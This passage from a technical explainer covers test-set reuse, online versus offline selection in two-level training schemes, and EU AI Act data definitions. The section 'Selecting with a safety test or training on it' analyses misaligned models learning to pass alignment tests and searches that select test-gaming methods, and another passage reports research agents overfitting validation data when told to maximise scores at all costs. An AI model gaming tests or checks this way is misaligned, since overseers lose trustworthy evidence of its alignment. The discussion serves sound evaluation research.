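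The method they propose, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns. It compares a model's average score on the training set with its average on the holdout set. If the difference is below a slightly random threshold, it returns only the training score. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with some random noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the experiment on random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

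### What reusing a test set has done in practice

Most real searches do less damage than the random-label experiment might suggest. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect by training 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks, with eight model designs per benchmark. In each of 30 runs per design, they drew new training, validation and test sets, trained 30 models with random settings, and compared the model that did best on the validation set with the one that did best on the test set.

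Choosing on the test set gave a statistically significant advantage on every benchmark. But on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the two rules led to the same test accuracy in 48% of runs, nearly always because they picked the same settings. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the accuracies matched in only 13% of runs. In 20 of 24 cases across the three benchmarks in the main results, the average advantage was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

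The model designs ranked almost the same when the researchers tuned all of them on the test set. But a comparison would still favour a model tuned on the test set over one tuned on validation data.

As a check, they also trained models directly on the test data. Accuracy on that data reached 100% on both image benchmarks and at least 98.9% on the language benchmarks. The test sets therefore distorted measured accuracy far more when used to train the weights than when used only to choose among 30 settings, where the effect was small.

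The 30 settings in each run were chosen at random, independently of earlier scores, so the experiment doesn't cover a long adaptive search. For that, Fregonara and colleagues cite earlier studies that built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after years of reuse. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 set and by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet set, but the models ranked in much the same order. The studies attribute most of the fall to differences between the old and new images. One possible reason for the lack of overfitting is that models trained on the same benchmark tend to make similar predictions, so a thousand of them offer much less variety than one might expect.

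Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, propose a related explanation, that successful training recipes are short. They tested it with AI research agents based on Claude Opus. Agents make better subjects than people because a researcher can start a new one with no memory of the previous one's work. One agent searched for a good model using validation scores. A second compressed the first agent's strategy into a short prompt, and a third had to reproduce the result using only that prompt and the training data.

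Prompts of 32 tokens were largely enough across eight datasets. One language model's recipe had about 30 non-default choices, yet compressing it to 16 tokens preserved its performance, which dropped sharply only at 8 tokens. Such short prompts work in large part because of the third agent's background knowledge, which lets a few abbreviations stand for a whole set of standard techniques.

In another experiment, the searching agent learned only whether each model beat the best so far, as in the third row of the table above. It did at least as well as an agent that received full scores. With 5,000 validation examples, Bertran and colleagues could guarantee that measured accuracy was within 2.4 points of true accuracy for the first model and within 4.7 points for the seventh improvement.

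They also gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. The validation score improved at 102 points, and at 38 of these it was more than 10% better than the score on separate holdout data. Those gains disappeared when a new agent tried to reproduce them from a short prompt. Both groups of agents were formally just choosing how to train a model, so much of the difference between a harmless search and a harmful one lay in the agents' access and instructions.

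More detailed feedback also makes it riskier to reuse a test set. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies benchmarks that measure several criteria and report the best result so far for any weighting of them. With a small, fixed number of criteria, the test set only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches about that logarithm, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten. An outer loop that receives separate scores on many benchmarks therefore needs larger test sets than one that receives a single number.

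### Selecting with a safety test or training on it

A policy can overfit to the test itself, as well as to the particular test cases discussed so far. New test cases of the same kind won't reveal this second problem. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, disagree about what this implies for tests that detect misaligned models.

The case for keeping such a test out of training starts with a hypothetical laboratory that has many ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of the resulting models are aligned. It also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. The laboratory trains models using randomly chosen ideas, discarding each model that fails the test, until one passes. Of every 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those also pass. A model that passes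 therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

Now suppose the laboratory adds a penalty for failing the test to the training loss. If a small change in the weights can make a misaligned model pass, training will probably make that change and leave the model misaligned. Nearly every model then passes, and the proportion of aligned ones stays at about 10%. The first figure follows from Bayes' rule, while the 10% is a judgement about what gradient descent is likely to do.

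The opposing argument is that training on the test can also make more models aligned. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\neg A\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid\neg A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

where A means that the model is aligned and T that it passes the test. Training on the test usually makes the first factor on the right smaller, but it may make the second larger. This could happen if a model acquires lasting values early on, when it is too weak to fool the test. The first two rows of this table are the example above, and the others use invented numbers to show that either approach can win.

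| Use of the test | Aligned before testing | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Training, with no real improvement | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Training, with some improvement | 20% | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| Training, with a large improvement | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

In the last row, the test has become useless, but the laboratory is still better off. However, it would need good evidence that training had really raised the proportion to 60%, and this test could no longer provide it.

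Selection also requires more training runs. Only 18% of models pass in the first row, so the laboratory needs between five and six runs on average to get one that passes. If it can do only one run, there is an 82% chance that the model will fail.

The 50% figure also assumes that attempts are independent, but ideas from the same researchers may succeed or fail together. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with 20% of models aligned, or hard, with none aligned. The average is still 10%. But if the laboratory keeps trying until a model passes, it will eventually get a passing model even when alignment is hard, so the overall chance that the passing model is aligned falls to 35%.

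The main weakness of the analogy with validation, conceded in the argument for selection, is that real validation isn't a series of random draws. Researchers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest score they can get, not just a pass. The outer loops that searched for loss functions and training methods all worked this way.

Suppose that 1% of the laboratory's ideas produce misaligned models that always pass. If the laboratory draws ideas at random, this lowers the proportion of aligned models among those that pass only slightly, from 50% to 47%. Suppose instead that the laboratory tries each idea many times and chooses the one with the highest pass rate. An idea that always produced aligned models would pass only 90% of the time, so the laboratory would choose an idea that passes 100% of the time, and the final model would be misaligned.

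A guided search can therefore fail in the same way as training on the test, even though no test result enters a weight update. The risk depends on whether the search can reach methods that game the test. An outer loop that changes only one penalty coefficient may not be able to reach any. The risk is greater for an agent that writes its own training code and data, because it can try many more kinds of methods.

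### The line in EU law

The EU's AI Act defines training, validation and testing data in a way that comes close to the distinction between inner and outer loops. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the definitions, defines training data as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters". Validation data is for evaluating the trained system and tuning "its non-learnable parameters and its learning process". Testing data is for independently evaluating the system to confirm its expected performance before it goes on the market or into service.

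Under these definitions, the clinic's old records are training data, and the results of the trials that chose α are validation data. If an outer loop uses scores to set every network weight, the evaluated episodes are training data because they fit learnable parameters. Weights on individual records are part of the learning process, so episodes used to tune them are probably validation data, even when they largely determine the policy. The definitions depend on what the data are used for, regardless of how much information passes from the data to the policy.

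Likewise, if the clinic uses a set labelled "test" to choose among 20 networks, it has used that set to tune the system, and the winner's score on it is no longer independent. This mismatch between label and use is common. Fregonara and colleagues note that the official PyTorch example for ImageNet keeps the checkpoint that scores best on the validation set, which researchers also commonly use as a test set when they report results.

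Trials on real patients may also fall under a separate definition, "testing in real-world conditions", which covers temporary tests outside a laboratory that gather data and assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements. If the clinic used the results to choose α, they would still fit the definition of validation data.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left the definitions of training, validation and testing data unchanged but reworded the rule on data quality for high-risk systems. Developers who train models for such systems must ensure that any training, validation and testing sets they use meet the Act's quality criteria, so they can't avoid those criteria by classifying trial results as validation data.

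## How to describe a two-level scheme accurately

Suppose the clinic wants to improve the language model that answers patients' questions. It has 50,000 preference pairs. An older model wrote the answers last year, and nurses then labelled them. An offline learner trains on these pairs, and an outer loop searches for a good loss function by trying 40 losses, choosing each new one based on the earlier scores.

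Training with each loss produces a model. The clinic freezes its weights and has it answer questions from 100 new patients, who mark each answer as helpful or unhelpful. An episode is one question, one answer and one mark, and a model's score is the share of its answers marked helpful. The clinic keeps the model with the highest score, tests it on 500 more patients, and reports the result whatever it is.

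### The data account

A description of this scheme should start from what each set of data did to the final model.

| Effect on the final model | Data | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Entered weight updates | Labelled pairs of answers | 50,000 pairs |
| Entered only the outer loop's scores | Answers from 40 trained models, with patients' marks | 4,000 episodes |
| Changed nothing | Answers from the chosen model, with patients' marks | 500 episodes |

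Readers can also tell from this account which score to trust. Suppose all 40 models are equally good and 80% of their answers are helpful. The highest of the 40 measured scores would still average about 88%, because a few models would score well above 80% by chance on their 100 patients. The test on 500 patients doesn't have this bias, because the clinic had already chosen the model, so its score would average 80%, with a standard error of 1.8 points.

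The outer loop can use far more data than training does, as it did in Alfano and colleagues' search on the walking robot. Describing only the training data would leave out nearly all the data used in that search.

### Four descriptions of the clinic's model

Only the search for a loss was online. Describing the model as "trained online" is wrong, because none of the 4,000 trial episodes entered a weight update. A reader might conclude from that description that the model had learned from its own answers, or that it could have memorised what patients asked during the trials.

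The training was offline, but "trained purely offline, with no environment interaction" is only half right because the clinic tried 40 models on 4,000 patients before choosing one. A hospital that can't run such trials might read this description and expect the same result from the 50,000 pairs alone. If it picked one of the 40 losses at random, it could expect only the average performance of the 40 models.

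"Offline learner, with its loss selected by online evaluation" is accurate and short enough for an abstract. It makes clear that the learner used fixed data and the choice of loss depended on new episodes. The clinic should also give the amounts, for example: "We trained the model offline on 50,000 preference pairs. We chose its loss from 40 candidates, tried one after another, by running each trained model with 100 patients. We then tested the chosen model on 500 other patients."

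The phrase "offline at deployment on a new task" doesn't describe the clinic's model, because the clinic uses the model for the same task it ran the search on. But it could describe a model that someone else trains with the same loss.

### Why the label depends on the task

Suppose a pharmacy trains a model to answer customers' questions about medicines, using 20,000 of its own preference pairs and the clinic's winning loss, unchanged. The pharmacy uses the 20,000 pairs to update the model's weights, and none of its episodes contribute to an outer loop's scores. The pharmacy needs no online data, even though the clinic needed 4,000 episodes to find the loss.

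The same loss is therefore part of an online procedure at the clinic and an offline one at the pharmacy. The phrase "at deployment" is confusing here, because training is normally over by then. "Trained offline on the pharmacy's data, with a loss selected by online evaluation on another task" would be clearer.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov count evaluations in a similar way. They describe benchmarks where researchers tune hyperparameters on proxy tasks and then run a single policy on the target task. The online evaluation budget on the target task is one, regardless of how many policies the researchers ran on the proxy tasks.

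This only works if the pharmacy keeps the loss's constants as well as its general form. DiscoPOP, the loss that Lu and colleagues found with β fixed at 0.05, had trouble converging when β was much lower or higher. If the pharmacy tried five values of β on its customers and kept the best, it would be selecting β by online evaluation on its own task.

The task also has to be new. If the clinic's patients also used the pharmacy and asked it the same questions, the clinic's trials would already have tested the loss on the pharmacy's task. A similar issue arises with *AutoPref* (2026), which searches for task-specific preference losses for neural networks that solve combinatorial problems. Anyone who uses one of these losses on the task it was selected for should include the search in the data account.

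Training with a loss that needs no online data on a new task provides no evidence that the loss works there. When Alfano and colleagues let the search shape the whole loss on the robot, the losses it found performed poorly on language models. One possible reason is that robot training had used these losses only on inputs between about −14 and −8, and their shape is less regular outside that range. The pharmacy should therefore test its model before relying on it.

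### Three changes to the example

Small changes to the clinic's procedure can make an accurate description wrong. Each row below changes the original scheme in one way.

| Scheme | Entered weight updates | Entered only the scores | Changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50,000 pairs | 4,000 episodes | 500 episodes |
| Trial answers join the dataset | 54,000 pairs, including 4,000 with trial answers | 4,000 patients' marks | 500 episodes |
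| A reward model replaces the patients in the search | 50,000 pairs | 4,000 answers, scored by the reward model | 500 episodes |
| The final test also picks the winner | 50,000 pairs | 6,500 episodes | None |

Suppose first that the clinic wants to train on the trial answers. For each of the 4,000 questions, the starting model writes a second answer and a nurse marks the better of the two. The clinic adds these pairs to the dataset and trains a new model on all 54,000 with the winning loss.

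The new pairs are only about 7% of the total, but the final model was no longer trained on a fixed dataset. This is growing-batch training with one added round. An accurate description would be "trained on 50,000 existing pairs and 4,000 pairs containing answers from our trial models, with the loss selected by online evaluation". The clinic also has to run the 500-patient test on the retrained model, because the outer loop never scored it.

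Bozkurt and colleagues allow a learner a limited number of new transitions, which it can use for evaluation or fine-tuning. A report on such a scheme should state how many were used for each, since a single total would hide the difference.

Suppose the clinic goes back to the original dataset but has a reward model, rather than patients, score the trial answers. The description becomes "offline learner, with its loss selected by a reward model's scores". One could still call this online evaluation, because the 40 models write new answers, but readers might assume that patients had judged those answers.

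An accurate description also states what data the reward model was fitted to. If the clinic fitted it to the same 50,000 pairs, no new human judgement influenced the choice of loss, but a misleading pattern in those pairs could distort both the training and the scores. If the clinic adjusted the reward model until its scores matched patients' marks, those patients influenced the choice.

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) raise a similar problem in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Methods that estimate a policy's value from logged data usually need online data to set their own hyperparameters. The paper therefore uses "fully offline" for a procedure that chooses both its policy and its hyperparameters from offline data alone.

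Their method SOReL fits several models of the environment to the records and trains a policy inside them. The median return across these models estimates how the policy will perform, and the spread indicates how reliable the estimate is. On simulated robots, its average error was less than a quarter of fitted Q evaluation's. A second method, TOReL, uses the learned models to tune other offline learners. It did about as well as or better than Jackson and colleagues' online bandit, without using any episodes for tuning.

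"Fully offline" is useful because it covers the whole procedure, whereas "offline" often covers only the learner. The clinic could call its selection by reward model fully offline if it had fitted the reward model to the 50,000 pairs and hadn't used patients to tune it. It should still define the term, since many readers will take "fully offline" to mean the same as "offline".

Finally, suppose the clinic goes back to having patients judge the answers but isn't sure that the highest-scoring model is the best. It gives the top five models the final test, with 500 patients each, and keeps whichever does best. The description "offline learner, with its loss selected by online evaluation" is still accurate, but all 2,500 test episodes have influenced the choice, so no independent test remains.

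The resulting bias may be small. If all five models gave helpful answers 80% of the time, the best measured score would average about 82%. The clinic could report the winner's measured score as a selection score, or run the winner with another 500 patients to get an independent score.

### How published papers describe their schemes

Some papers openly report online selection. *From Observation to Intervention*, the study of bus holding, reports choosing hyperparameters by "simulating the resulting policies' performances in the 'real environment'". This wording makes clear that the choice depended on running the policies, and the inner quotation marks are appropriate because the "real environment" is a simulator. The paper then repeats the selection using only offline estimates, so readers can see both procedures.

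Alfano and colleagues describe each level accurately. In their main text, they say the learner has only the dataset and "cannot collect further data". In an appendix, they add that "the outer loop is the agent evaluation on the environment (online)". This clear account of the division would have been more useful near the start of the paper. They do explain in the main text that each trained policy runs for 100 trajectories, but a reader who stops at the introduction will learn only that the new algorithms are offline.

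Lu and colleagues also use "offline" correctly to describe the losses and the training. Their claim of "successful transfer to held-out tasks" is less clear, because they chose DiscoPOP partly for its results on those tasks. The abstract calls DiscoPOP the best performing of the discovered losses, but it ranked sixth among the seven leading losses on the benchmark that guided the search. Describing DiscoPOP as "chosen partly for its results on further tasks" would have avoided both misunderstandings.

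Both levels of a two-level scheme can also be offline while the selection around them is online. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Choi and Hong, 2026) presents RAPO, a method that adjusts, during training, the balance between imitating the recorded actions and seeking high estimated values. RAPO makes a trial update on one small batch of records, judges the result on another, and changes the balance accordingly. This outer loop runs no episodes, so the paper's statement that learning takes place "without further environment interaction" is accurate.

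The researchers also had to choose a learning rate, which sets how quickly the balance changes. For each task, they tried three rates and kept the one with the highest average score over four training runs. At 50 episodes per run, this took 600 episodes per task, or 9,000 across the 15 tasks, for the main version of the method. The main results report the same scores the researchers used to choose the rates, so the paper has no separate final test.

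The choice of rate greatly affected scores on some tasks. On one dataset for a hopping robot, the highest of the three rates gave the best score, 101.8, compared with 83.9 for the lowest. On another dataset for the same robot, the highest rate gave 45.4 and the lowest gave 111.0. The table compares average scores with those of TD3+BC, the method that RAPO modifies here.

| Method | Walking and running tasks | Maze tasks |
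|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 80.8 | 31.7 |
| RAPO, lowest rate on every task | 87.4 | 64.2 |
| RAPO, best rate for each task | 91.7 | 70.0 |

Most of the improvement remains without separate tuning for each task. Cho and colleagues helpfully published the scores needed for this comparison. Their scheme would be best described as "an offline learner that adapts its own penalty, with one learning rate per task selected by online evaluation".

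The selected rates also affect a comparison within the paper. Cho and colleagues tested two simpler ways of judging a trial update, which averaged 78.8 and 79.4 across all tasks, against 83.0 for the full method. All three used the learning rates that worked best for the full method, so the simpler versions might have scored closer to it with rates chosen for them.

### What to report

A report on a two-level scheme should state:

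- where the training data came from and when, including who or what produced and labelled them
- what the outer loop could change, such as a penalty, a loss function or the data themselves
- how many policies the outer loop evaluated, how many episodes each one ran, and who or what scored them
- whether earlier scores influenced later choices, and whether the outer loop reused the same test cases
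- which test, if any, nobody used until the final policy was fixed.

The date matters because a fixed dataset can contain the results of earlier deployments. If the older model wrote the answers in the 50,000 pairs while the clinic was using it, the new model comes from the latest round of a longer growing-batch process. Training is still offline within this round, but a hospital that had never used such a model couldn't have collected the same data. The date also helps readers judge whether the training data could include questions from a benchmark that was already public.

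The report should give both the number of policies and the number of episodes for every method it compares. Evaluating forty policies for 100 episodes each takes the same 4,000 episodes as evaluating four policies for 1,000 each, but the second search considers far fewer policies and measures each one more accurately. In one of Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's robot comparisons, BCQ had the best result with 13 settings, but another method, PLAS, overtook it once PLAS had 14 or more.

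A report should also specify whether the search worked through a fixed list of losses or was adaptive, using earlier scores to design new losses, because "We tested 40 losses" would be true of either. *AutoPref* uses an adaptive search, in which a language model proposes new losses after seeing earlier ones with their scores, and the best become the starting point for the next round.

A count of episodes doesn't cover all the information a method uses about the environment. Jackson and colleagues note that several methods learn a model of the environment but not when an episode should end. The people who implement these methods copy that rule from the real environment's code. Jackson and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable with earlier ones, but they consider it unrealistic and encourage others to avoid it. A report should mention any such rule, because a team with only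 the dataset wouldn't have it.
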